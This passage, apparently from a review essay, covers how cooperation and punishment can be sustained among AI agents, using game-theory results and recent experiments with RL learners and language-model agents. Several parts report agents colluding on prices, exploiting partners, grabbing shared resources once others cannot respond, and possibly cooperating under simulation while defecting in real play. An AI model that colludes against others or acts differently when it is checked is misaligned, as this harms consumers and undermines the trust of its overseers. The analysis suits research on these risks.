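The result is only partly reciprocal. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds, and in 99.8% towards the end. In games between DUOS and an ordinary learner, both cooperated about half the time at first, but by the end the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed these games with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS had therefore drawn the learner into one-sided cooperation by changing its strategy over time. In a more complex game in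 which agents collect coins on a grid, DUOS became an ordinary learner and did not shape the other agent's learning.

Hiding information can even help agents cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Half of an agent's partners were other learning agents, and half followed fixed strategies drawn at random. Agents had to work out which kind of partner they faced from the partner's actions. The learning agents came to cooperate with one another. Agents ended up defecting when they were told at the start whom they were facing, or when they trained only with other learners.

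Weis and colleagues attribute this to how the agents adapt. An agent that must identify its partner learns to adjust its play during the game. Another agent can exploit this by pressing it into one-sided cooperation, as DUOS does with ordinary learners. When two agents that have learned to exploit partners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. If agents know their partner from the start, they don't need to adapt, so neither can influence the other this way.

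Observed behaviour can also be enough to model partners whose strategies are fixed. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that joins a group whose members help one another on the basis of reputation. When the agent modelled the others' strategies from public information alone, it reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, the same as when it had direct access to their strategies.

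In Lee and colleagues' tournament and Weis and colleagues' experiments, agents always saw their partners' actions correctly. Even with accurate observations, a 20-round match contains only a few examples of how a partner responds to each outcome, and wrong observations would make DUOS's estimates even rougher. Neither study measures how inaccurate observations can become before shaping fails.

### Training language models to reciprocate

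Language models learn about cooperation and revenge from human writing, but further training can override what they learned. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*) trained several open-source models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-agent games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models came to play selfishly in all three, including one game without communication and one in which the agents could exchange messages.

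Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is how much better an action turns out for an agent than expected. Let a_t be A's advantage in round t, and b_t the advantage that A's and B's actions in that round bring B. When A learns from its action in round t, it replaces a_t with

a_t + β·δ·b_t·Σ_{k<t} δ^(t−k)·a_k,

where β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose β = 1, δ = 0.9, and A did 2 points worse than expected in the previous round. If the present round leaves B 1 point better off than expected, the extra term is 0.9·1·(0.9·−2), or −1.62, so A becomes less likely to repeat its action. If A had done 2 points better than expected, the term would be +1.62 and A would learn to be generous.

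The agent learns to treat its partner according to the agent's own recent results, much like Peysakhovich and Lerer's agent. Older results count for less, so a partner cannot build up credit indefinitely. Training requires the partner's advantages, which depend on the partner's private rewards, but the trained agent acts only on its own observations. Trained agents cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners, and a new learner trained against one of them could not exploit it.

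An agent's training partner can determine whether it learns to punish defection. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against simple rivals whose prices it could see. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never learned to punish a price cut. Models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, the two kinds of model earned almost the same profits, 1.50 and 1.49 times the competitive level. But when one firm cut its price by 10%, the first kind did not react, while the second kind matched the cut, making it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

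Neither kind of reciprocating agent learned the price war that would have stopped the rival's undercutting altogether. The second kind tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses per run. Ordinary Q-learners found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed about 30 times as much experience.

### Language models that see only totals

Developers can also tell a language model to reciprocate. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in ten-round games. In one game, agents bid for shares of a resource. The researchers used the prompt to explain the benefits of low bids and to instruct the agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. The agents learned to bid less and came close to the best joint payoff.

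In the other game, agents chose how much to produce. An agent that produced x earned x times the difference between 15 and total output. In the equilibrium of the one-off game with two agents, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If both produced 3.75, each would earn about 28. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round five. When the researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut back to 2.5. In another game, cooperation weakened near the end, and an agent played its selfish best reply in the final round.

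Groups of more than two agents still cooperated when each agent could see what every other agent did. When agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not approach the best joint payoff. Yao and colleagues report no figures for this comparison. Because an agent needs only the total to work out its own payoff, they conclude that the models care about fairness and are not fully rational.

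A simpler explanation is that an agent seeing only the total cannot tell who raised output, so it cannot follow a rule such as "match your opponent". Yao and colleagues also say that agents in this setting do not know how many opponents they have. In the production game, the best total is 7.5 regardless of the number of agents, but an agent needs that number to work out its own share. Green and Porter's firms cooperate while observing only a noisy price, but they know how many firms there are and have agreed on a threshold.

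Tran and Yu come closer to testing punishment under noise. They simulated a financial market in which two traders know an asset's true value. Larger orders by one trader move the price against both, so the traders would earn more if both placed smaller orders. Random orders from other people hide what each trader does. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate for a single period, and compared the other trader's behavior in the two versions.

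Qwen3-8B agents instructed to punish deviations did so when they could see each other's orders, raising their trading intensity by 0.34. When they saw only total orders, they raised it by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, and deviating was profitable. Tran and Yu classify this punishment as false alarms. If both traders are holding back, the most profitable deviation typically changes the total by only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the random orders. A single period's total therefore gives almost no evidence of a deviation, and a model that reacts to it will mostly punish random changes in orders.

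Without such instructions, none of the models punished defection in the trading market, even when orders were visible. In a pricing game with visible prices, GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted agents to do so. It matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. Even so, GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

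What models write does not reliably predict whether they will punish. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fish and colleagues in which inserting concerns about price wars into agents' plans raised prices. Tran and Yu found that several open-weight models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. Concerns about price wars may keep prices high even if no agent would start one.

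GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in Tran and Yu's study, took part only in the trading market, where it behaved competitively. None of the experiments described here included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Shared resources and misdirected punishment

Visibility also affects how much language models contribute to a group. In a public goods game from *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents gave about 60% of their money when contributions were visible and about 35% when they were not. Each average comes from only five simulations, and the models are now at least two years old.

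The option to punish may not increase cooperation among language model agents. When people play public goods games, being able to fine others raises contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it slightly lowered the models' contributions, and models that contributed more received more punishment. People who punish generous contributors may be retaliating for earlier fines, but among the models there was almost no correlation between being fined in one round and fining others in the next. The paper presents these results as preliminary.

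Groups of language models also often fail to preserve a shared resource. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), most groups in a 2024 test called GovSim used theirs up, and in later experiments stronger reasoning did not reliably bring cooperation. Early restraint can also be misleading. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one agent, the king, has more power over a shared resource than the other three. With both GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when the others could no longer respond.

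Language models can also cooperate for reasons unrelated to punishment. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that models cooperated at high rates in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, mostly unconditionally or by playing tit-for-tat. The probability of another round made little difference to how much they cooperated, although the threat of punishment depends on future rounds.

Their play is also inconsistent, which makes cheating harder to spot. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares each model's choices in ten-round games with the simple strategy they most resemble. Models departed from that strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 near the top of this range. If all these departures were accidental defections, two agents at the upper rate would set off grim trigger in under three rounds on average, and two at the lower rate in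 about seven. Some departures are probably deliberate, such as defecting near the end of a game. As with agents that explore, an agreement that tolerated accidental defections would also let an agent pass off deliberate ones as accidents.

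## Can cooperation last among many agents who see little of each other?

When two agents stay together, each at least knows whom to punish. In a large group whose members keep changing partners, a defector can move on before its victim can retaliate, and its next partner may know nothing about it. A signal shared by the whole group, such as the water level of a common reservoir, also helps little, because one agent's conduct barely affects it.

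### Punishment by strangers

Economists call it community enforcement when agents other than the victim punish a defector. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that this can work even if each agent knows only what happened in its own encounters. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes the strategy. All agents start by cooperating, but an agent that has defected or met a defector defects in every later round, whoever its partner is. Defection spreads from agent to agent until it reaches the one that started it.

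Suppose 1,000 agents pair up at random in every round and play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. After one defection, two agents defect in the next round, about four in the round after, and nearly all of them within a dozen rounds. Until then the first defector keeps meeting cooperators, so it earns 4 in about ten rounds. Deterring the first defection requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.89, compared with 1/3 for a fixed pair and 0.54 for a community of four.

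The threat also has to be credible. An agent that has just met the first defector could keep cooperating for one more round, which would lose it 1 point but slow the contagion. The delay gives it about 0.4 more encounters with cooperators, each worth 3 points more than an encounter with a defector. If δ is above about 0.97, the gain outweighs the loss, so very patient victims would not pass the punishment on. Kandori's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that cooperating with a defector brings a very large loss, but Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

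Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this with milder punishment. After each round, a public random draw may trigger an amnesty, and everyone then cooperates again. Agents gain less from slowing the contagion if an amnesty may end it anyway. At δ = 0.99, a 9% chance of an amnesty after each round lowers the effective δ to 0.90, which is high enough to deter the first defector and low enough to make its victims punish. Without a public draw, the agents can split the rounds into ten separate games, each played every tenth round, as Bhaskar and Obara's pairs do with seven.

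Contagion does not work in every game, because punishing a stranger is not always the best reply in a single round. A buyer cheated by one seller still does best to trust the next, who is probably honest, so she has no reason to spread the punishment. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz in which cheated buyers keep trading as normal until an agreed later date. By then, they expect so many others to have been cheated that refusing to trade is in their own interest.

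### Mistakes and noise

In Kandori's version, a single mistake ends cooperation for good. If each of the 1,000 agents defects by accident once in a million rounds, cooperation should collapse within about a thousand rounds. With Ellison's amnesties, punishment lasts about ten rounds after each accident, so it is in force only about 1% of the time. Ellison concludes that contagious punishments "need not be extraordinarily fragile", but his result holds only when accidents are rare. A thousand ε-greedy learners that each played D by accident in 5% of rounds would cause about fifty accidents every round, and each amnesty would fail immediately.

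In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) calculate how much noise a community can withstand and still cooperate. In their model, an encounter succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails otherwise. Agents see a new partner's whole record of successes and failures, but not who caused each failure. The best strategy is a tolerant form of contagion. After each failure, a cooperator becomes a permanent defector with some probability, and cooperators defect when they meet a defector. New agents gradually replace old ones, so defectors don't take over completely.

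The table shows the highest average payoff that long-lived agents can reach this way. It assumes that two partners never settle for mutual defection when cooperation is also an equilibrium between them and is better for both. The last column uses the earlier formula for two agents that share a noisy signal.

| Cooperative encounters that succeed | Changing partners | Fixed partner |
|---|---|---|
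| 99% | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| 95% | 2.77 | 2.95 |
| 90% | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| 88% | 1.00 | 2.86 |

A failure in a fixed pair hurts only the two agents involved, but in a community, an innocent agent that meets a defector also gets a failure on its record, which may turn it into a defector too. With these payoffs, cooperation becomes impossible once more than one in nine cooperative encounters fail. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are better suited to low-stakes dealings, where the gain from defecting is small.

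Agents that never cooperate cause more trouble than occasional accidents. After an amnesty, Ellison's agents expect nearly everyone to cooperate. But if some agents always defect, an agent that has met several of them may doubt that cooperating is worthwhile. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, prove that such "bad types" make cooperation impossible in large anonymous groups, assuming that their number follows a sufficiently smooth probability distribution. Letting agents recognise one another helps little. Cooperation in a group of N agents still fails if (1−δ)·√N is large, so a group a hundred times larger needs a horizon at least ten times longer. Splitting into smaller groups can help, but the agents then lose some opportunities to trade. A later version by Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) extends the result to other games. For instance, when firms choose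 how much to produce and demand is linear, industry profits fall to zero as the number of firms grows.

### Sampling a partner's past

Agents may be able to find out something about a stranger before dealing with it. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study a very large population in which each agent sees a random sample of its new partner's past actions. A few agents follow fixed rules whatever the others do. The rest, the normal agents, maximise their long-run average payoff and base their decision only on the sample.

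If agents see at least two of a partner's past actions and cooperation is possible at all, normal agents must follow essentially one pattern. They cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some defect and others cooperate. If they all ignored a single defection, an agent could defect occasionally, and partners would rarely see two defections. If they all punished it, each defection would lead about two later partners to defect, each of those defections would lead to two more, and cooperation would collapse.

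In Heller and Mohlin's example, each player earns 1 point from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector earns 2 and a lone cooperator earns −3. Agents see two of their partner's past actions, and the committed agents cooperate or defect at random. One sixth of normal agents defect after seeing a single defection. On average, two later partners see each defection, and being punished lowers an agent's payoff by 4 points, from 1 to −3. The expected loss from defecting is therefore 2·(1/6)·4, or about 1.33 points.

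The gain from defecting depends on the partner. It is 1 point if the partner cooperates and 3 if the partner defects.

| Defections in the sample | Chance that the partner defects | Gain from defecting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 0 | 1.00 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1.33 | Either |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.00 | Defect |

This works because defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. If the reverse is true, agents gain most by defecting against partners with clean records, so a clean record brings no benefit. Heller and Mohlin prove that, apart from some special cases, always defecting is then the only equilibrium that survives the presence of a few committed agents. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 1 point whether the partner cooperates or defects. Cooperation is still an equilibrium in this borderline case, but it is not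 evolutionarily stable.

### Why seeing less can help

Heller and Mohlin also vary what agents learn about each sampled encounter.

| What the sample shows | When cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | Defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator |
| Only whether both agents cooperated | A lone defector gains less than half of what its victim loses |
| Both agents' actions | A lone defector gains less than half of what its victim loses |
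| The partner's action, but only if the other agent cooperated | In every prisoner's dilemma |

The second row describes disputes in which each side blames the other and nobody can check who is right. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defector gains 1 point and loses 3 whenever a later partner punishes it, so one punishment for every three defections is enough to deter it. But the dispute also appears on the victim's record, so victims are punished as often as defectors. Three defections therefore lead to two more on average, and the chain dies out. If a lone defector earned 5 instead of 4, deterrence would take two punishments for every three defections. Three defections would then lead to four more, and defection would spread through the population.

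Seeing both actions does not solve this problem. When the temptation to defect is that strong, punishments must be so common that an agent that defected while its partner cooperated is more likely to be a normal agent that was punishing someone than a committed one. Mutual defection, by contrast, usually involves at least one committed agent. Normal agents would therefore have more reason to punish a partner for mutual defection than for exploiting a cooperator, and exploitation would go unpunished.

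Cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if the sample of a partner's past actions leaves out those taken against defectors. An agent can then punish a defector without damaging its own reputation. A rating site could leave these actions out by deleting the record of how a trader treated anyone who cheated in the same transaction, if it could tell who had cheated.

### How much information does each agent need?

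Some groups have no individual records and see only a common signal. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) extend their earlier limit on cooperation under imprecise monitoring to groups of any size. In their model, each agent's action produces an individual outcome, such as success or failure at a task, with random noise that is independent across agents. The signal depends only on these outcomes.

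They measure the signal's information by its channel capacity, C, a concept from communications engineering. For each way the agents might play, the signal reduces uncertainty about the outcomes by some average amount, and C is the largest of these amounts. Dividing C by the number of agents, N, gives the per-capita channel capacity. A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit, or 0.69 in the natural units the paper uses, which in a group of 1,000 agents is at most 0.0007 per agent.

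Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in every Nash equilibrium,

average gain from deviating ≤ K·√( δ/(1−δ) × C/N ),

where K depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. If C/N is far below the discount rate, 1−δ, the right-hand side is close to zero, and agents must behave almost as they would in a one-off game. With a fixed set of possible signals, a group a thousand times larger needs a horizon about a thousand times longer.

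This result depends on independent noise. If agents never made mistakes, a single public signal showing whether anyone had defected could support cooperation in a group of any size. But if each of 1,000 agents independently defects by accident 1% of the time, someone defects in practically every round, so one more defection almost never changes the signal.

The limit also holds only on average across agents, so a few agents can still face strong incentives. If one seller serves thousands of buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, a single signal about the seller may be enough to sustain cooperation.

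The converse is nearly true. Suppose a random audit publicly reveals each agent's outcome with probability η in every round. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for this case as (1−δ)·N·ln(N)/C approaches zero. Apart from constants, the two results differ only by the factor ln(N), which is about 7 for 1,000 agents. This factor arises because an unusually long run of bad luck for any one agent disrupts cooperation for everyone, and in a larger group, someone is more likely to have such a run.

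Audits let the group punish individuals rather than everyone at once. In what Sugaya and Wolitzky call a team equilibrium, the agents' future payoffs all move in a fixed relation to one another, as when a price war hurts every firm. They show that team equilibria support cooperation only if 1/(1−δ) grows roughly exponentially with N, however precise the signal is.

For example, suppose each agent receives 1 point plus 3 times the share of the others that cooperate, and loses 1 point if it cooperates. Each agent then gets 3 points if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. Each agent accidentally does the opposite of what it intends 10% of the time, and everyone switches to defection forever if too many agents defect in one round. With the best threshold, this threat deters defection among 100 agents if δ is about 0.99. Among 1,000 agents, 1−δ would have to be below about one in two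 billion. With a low threshold, accidents alone would soon trigger permanent defection, and with a high one, a single agent's defection would almost never affect whether the threshold was crossed. If everyone could see each agent's action, a fine of just over 1 point per defection would be enough for a group of any size.

Real cartels with many members rely on individual punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers. The federation monitors each member's sales and can impound syrup, impose fines and eventually seize farms.

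When partners rotate in pairs, each agent sees its own partner's action, so C grows in proportion to N. The community has plenty of information, but it is scattered among the agents, and the difficulty is getting it to those who need it. Online ratings also provide separate information about each agent, and they make it public.

### Q-learners that choose their partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much scattered information agents need in order to learn to cooperate. Thirty Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, every agent chose a partner, which could not refuse. Each agent remembered the last action it knew of for every other agent, and used these memories to choose partners and decide whether to cooperate.

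When agents knew only how others had treated them, and only the agent that had chosen its partner updated its method of choosing, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. When both partners updated their methods, mutual cooperation rose above 40%. Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both actions, and mutual cooperation rose above 90% after four phases.

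| Training episodes | Outcomes | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | One-sided defection is most common | All four types are about equally common |
| 1,000–12,500 | Mutual defection drops; mutual cooperation and one-sided defection are about equally common | Unconditional cooperators decline slightly as others learn to exploit them |
| 12,500–17,000 | Mutual cooperation rises sharply | Tit-for-tat spreads |
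| After 17,000 | Over 90% mutual cooperation | Tit-for-tat is most common, followed by unconditional cooperation |

The four types were unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat and its reverse. Tit-for-tat here copies the partner's last known action, even if that action was towards another agent. Agents can therefore retaliate against a defector they have never played against.

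The observers also led agents to choose more partners, an average of 4.26 different ones per episode compared with only 1.5 without observers. Agents without observers suffered when a familiar partner changed its strategy.

Cooperation was harder to sustain in larger populations. With 50 agents and one observer per game, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second observer brought it back above 90%. A likely reason for the drop is that agents' memories of each other go out of date. In each round, an agent plays about two games and watches one, so it learns of about four actions whether it has 29 potential partners or 49.

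Cooperation took about twice as long to appear when agents explored half as much. When they explored five times as much, it appeared sooner but stayed below 80%, because more agents cooperated unconditionally and fewer punished defectors.

### Defecting against strangers

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, removed all information about strangers. Twenty Q-learners started in random pairs and played a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either partner could end the relationship, and agents without a partner then formed new random pairs. Agents could use one rule for their first round with a partner and another for all later rounds.

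Almost all agents quickly learned to defect in the first round. Most then learned to stay with a new partner who had defected anyway, since any other stranger would also defect. Over the next 100,000 episodes, they learned to leave partners that defected in later rounds. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation spread only after that. Mutual cooperation levelled off at about 75% of games after roughly five million episodes of 20 rounds each. When agents could not choose to stay with a partner, they soon defected all the time.

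The first-round defection, which game theorists call hazing, lowers what an agent earns at the start of each new relationship. If new partners cooperated at once, a cheat could earn 5 points from a different victim in every round. With hazing, an agent that cheats an established partner gains 2 points, then loses 2 by earning 1 instead of 3 in its first round with someone new. Because the gain and loss cancel out, hazing alone barely deters cheating. But cooperators tend to stay together, so most agents looking for partners are defectors, and a cheat may need several attempts to find another cooperator.

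When Russell and colleagues also allowed a separate rule for the second round, most agents learned to defect in both of the first two rounds. This longer hazing period should deter cheating more strongly, but mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes. Two rounds of hazing use up more of each relationship, and Russell and colleagues add that the extra choices make it harder for agents to learn which strategies succeed in the long run.

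These results do not contradict the impossibility theorems. The agents could choose or keep their partners, whereas the theorems assume random matching. The groups were also small, with at most 50 members, and no agent was permanently committed to defecting, so every defector could learn to cooperate once defection no longer benefited it.

### Errors and lies in reputations

In both experiments, agents saw actions without error. Under Heller and Mohlin's rule, cooperation can survive small errors. Suppose agents misread 1% of the actions they sample as defections. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, every three apparent defections cause one real one, which goes on record and can cause others. Normal agents then defect in about 0.5% of encounters. If the records show only that a dispute took place, the figure doubles to 1%, because each defection also goes on the victim's record. A higher temptation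 to defect means each error leads to more defections, until at some point they multiply without limit.

Leung and colleagues' tit-for-tat agents are less forgiving, because they all retaliate after a single known defection. They also don't distinguish exploitation from punishment. If A defects against a known cheat, an observer that hasn't heard about the cheat remembers A as a defector and may retaliate against it. Such cases were rare in the experiment once cooperation was established, because agents explored in only 1% of decisions, but frequent observation errors would create many more.

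Agents also could not lie, because observers did not share what they saw. If they did, an agent could falsely accuse its rivals to attract more partners, and a cheat could accuse its victim. The earlier remedy for two agents was to ensure that neither gains or loses from its own report, which is difficult when agents compete for partners. If nobody can check an accusation, the community can treat it as a dispute and mark both the accuser and the accused. By Heller and Mohlin's condition, this can work with the payoffs in Leung and colleagues' experiment, but not with the higher temptation to defect in Russell and colleagues' experiment.

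Messages can help sustain cooperation even when they can't be verified. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, consider a population with a few bad types, where agents recognise one another but rarely meet the same partner twice. They prove that cooperation is impossible without explicit communication but becomes possible if partners can talk when they meet, even though messages don't directly affect payoffs and agents can lie.

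Reputations also don't deter defectors who can discard them by returning under a new name, which is one reason people are interested in identity systems for AI agents. Hazing offers some protection without any records because an agent that takes a new name has to go through it again, though honest newcomers have to go through it too.

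## How does cooperative AI research frame the problem, and what does it offer besides detection?

Statistical tests, periodic reviews and reputations all rely on an agent's past behavior. Cooperative AI researchers, who study how AI can help people and machines achieve joint gains, also look for ways to make an agent's plans readable in advance or to bind the agent to them.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues (2020) set out the field's agenda and sort the abilities that cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Hidden strategies come under understanding. Agents can sustain cooperation only if each has some idea of how the others would respond to defection. Dafoe and colleagues doubt that agents can learn this from behaviour alone, since "strategy itself is unobservable and subject to incentives to misrepresent". They suggest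 studying the causes of behaviour, such as preferences and beliefs. Studying these causes helps only up to a point, since payoffs alone do not show whether an agent would retaliate.

Communication lets an agent describe its strategy, but an agent that plans to cheat has a reason to lie. A commitment makes the description reliable by removing or penalising the agent's other options, and institutions supply the rules, records and enforcement. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the value of commitment with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which both agents already know all the payoffs, so better information would not help. If A promised to cooperate unconditionally, B would defect and earn 4. But if A could bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B would do best to cooperate.

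*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, which is cooperation that harms others or that the system's designers did not want. Two of its seven risk factors bear directly on hidden defection. Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something relevant, such as its own strategy, that another does not. Commitment problems arise when others cannot rely on an agent to do its part. Dafoe and colleagues note that solutions to the two problems can substitute for each other. For example, if agent B cannot break an agreement, agent A does not need to watch B.

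### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once, but each submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the familiar payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The simplest cooperative program he describes is this:

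```
CooperateWithCopies(other_program):
    if other_program == this_program: return C
    else: return D
```

Suppose both agents submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. Both then earn 3. If A submits a different program, B's program defects and A earns at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing its program alone, so this is a program equilibrium. The agents need no patience and no record of past play, because A can read B's program and see that it would defect before choosing its own.

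Economists described programs of this kind in the 1980s. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used them to prove a folk theorem, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Under the theorem, agents that submit programs to play a game once can achieve any payoffs they could reach by randomising independently, as long as each agent gets at least its punishment payoff.

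However, exact matching is fragile. If B renames a variable or adds a comment, the two texts differ, both programs defect, and each agent earns 1. Two programmers who independently had the same idea would almost certainly write different texts.

One repair is a program called Fair Bot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two Fair Bots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both Fair Bots cooperate. If P were provable, each would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, so P would be true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove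 P, and both programs cooperate. No computer can search through all possible proofs, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when the programs search only proofs up to a fixed length.

Fair Bot also cooperates with programs that would tolerate defection. Prudent Bot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Prudent Bot thus learns from the code whether the other program would tolerate defection, which an agent in the repeated game could find out only by defecting.

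The second repair uses simulation:

```
GroundedFairBot(other_program):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: return other_program(this_program)
```

When two of these programs meet, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, until one of them takes the first branch and cooperates. Every program further up the chain copies that action. At ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. If a program always defected, its opponent would cooperate only with probability ε, so it would earn 1 + 3ε. This is no better than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3. As Cooper and colleagues explain, such programs in effect simulate a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The discount factor is then 1 − ε, which must be at least 1/3, as for grim trigger.

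Oesterheld proves that Fair Bot, Prudent Bot and the simulating program cooperate with one another, provided Prudent Bot's standard of proof allows for the small probability ε. None of them cooperates with the program that matches copies.

Simulation becomes harder with three agents. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. A program could simulate only one of the others, chosen at random, but it might then punish the wrong agent. For example, A might punish B for defecting in the simulation when B was punishing C. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many rounds they simulate and lets each program reconstruct the whole history. They prove a folk theorem for this version and show that, without shared random numbers,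 programs based on simulation cannot achieve all the outcomes covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

### Reading a trained network

The rule for when to defect may take up a single line in a short program, but a large neural network has no such line because its behaviour depends on billions of weights acting together. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, point out that a single unit can represent several unrelated concepts. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a network will do. Even ordinary code has proved hard to analyse. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three did not use it and played at random.

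A can use simulation without understanding the network. If A can run a copy of B, it can see how B responds to defection without defecting in the real game. On the shared data link, A needs about 70 rounds to detect a cheat, and it could play them against the copy before the first real round. But the copy needs the same instructions, memory and tools as the real agent, and it must be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Otherwise, B could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

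Agents may also be able to cooperate without seeing each other's full code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that base cooperation on how similar they are to each other. Alternatively, a language model could write a short program that makes the final choice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, find that language models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

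Glass replaces code with plain English. In his game, one agent has a sum of money and either shares it equally with another or keeps it all. Each agent's strategy is a short document, and a language model reads both documents and determines what the first agent's strategy requires. Glass ran a tournament with nine strategies. The winning strategy was to share only with agents that would share with it, while "always share" and "always take" came last.

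A reader of plain English can recognise the same strategy in different words, but it can also mistake a cooperative strategy for a selfish one. With Glass's payoffs, an agent gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, so this kind of false punishment is very harmful. The tournament also leaves out deception, because the language model carries out each strategy as written. Deployed agents may not do what their documents say, just as some of Tran and Yu's models wrote about retaliation but never retaliated.

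B could also show A one program and run another, a possibility Hammond and colleagues raise for companies that deploy agents. As a partial safeguard, B can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights and attach to each action a proof that the network with this fingerprint produced it. Some of these proofs do not reveal the weights. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reports that such proofs were then feasible for networks up to the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made those networks 10 to 20 times slower. Even a valid proof would not show that the network's inputs were true, or that B had no second agent acting for it elsewhere.

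### Binding commitments

Agents that cannot read each other's strategies may still be able to limit what they can do. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two such devices, mediators and contracts, with repeated play and reputation.

A mediator acts for any agent that delegates its decision, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A earns 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B does not delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best choice anyway. A therefore never loses by delegating. Once both have delegated, neither can secretly defect unless it can act outside the arrangement, as a shop could by offering customers a private discount.

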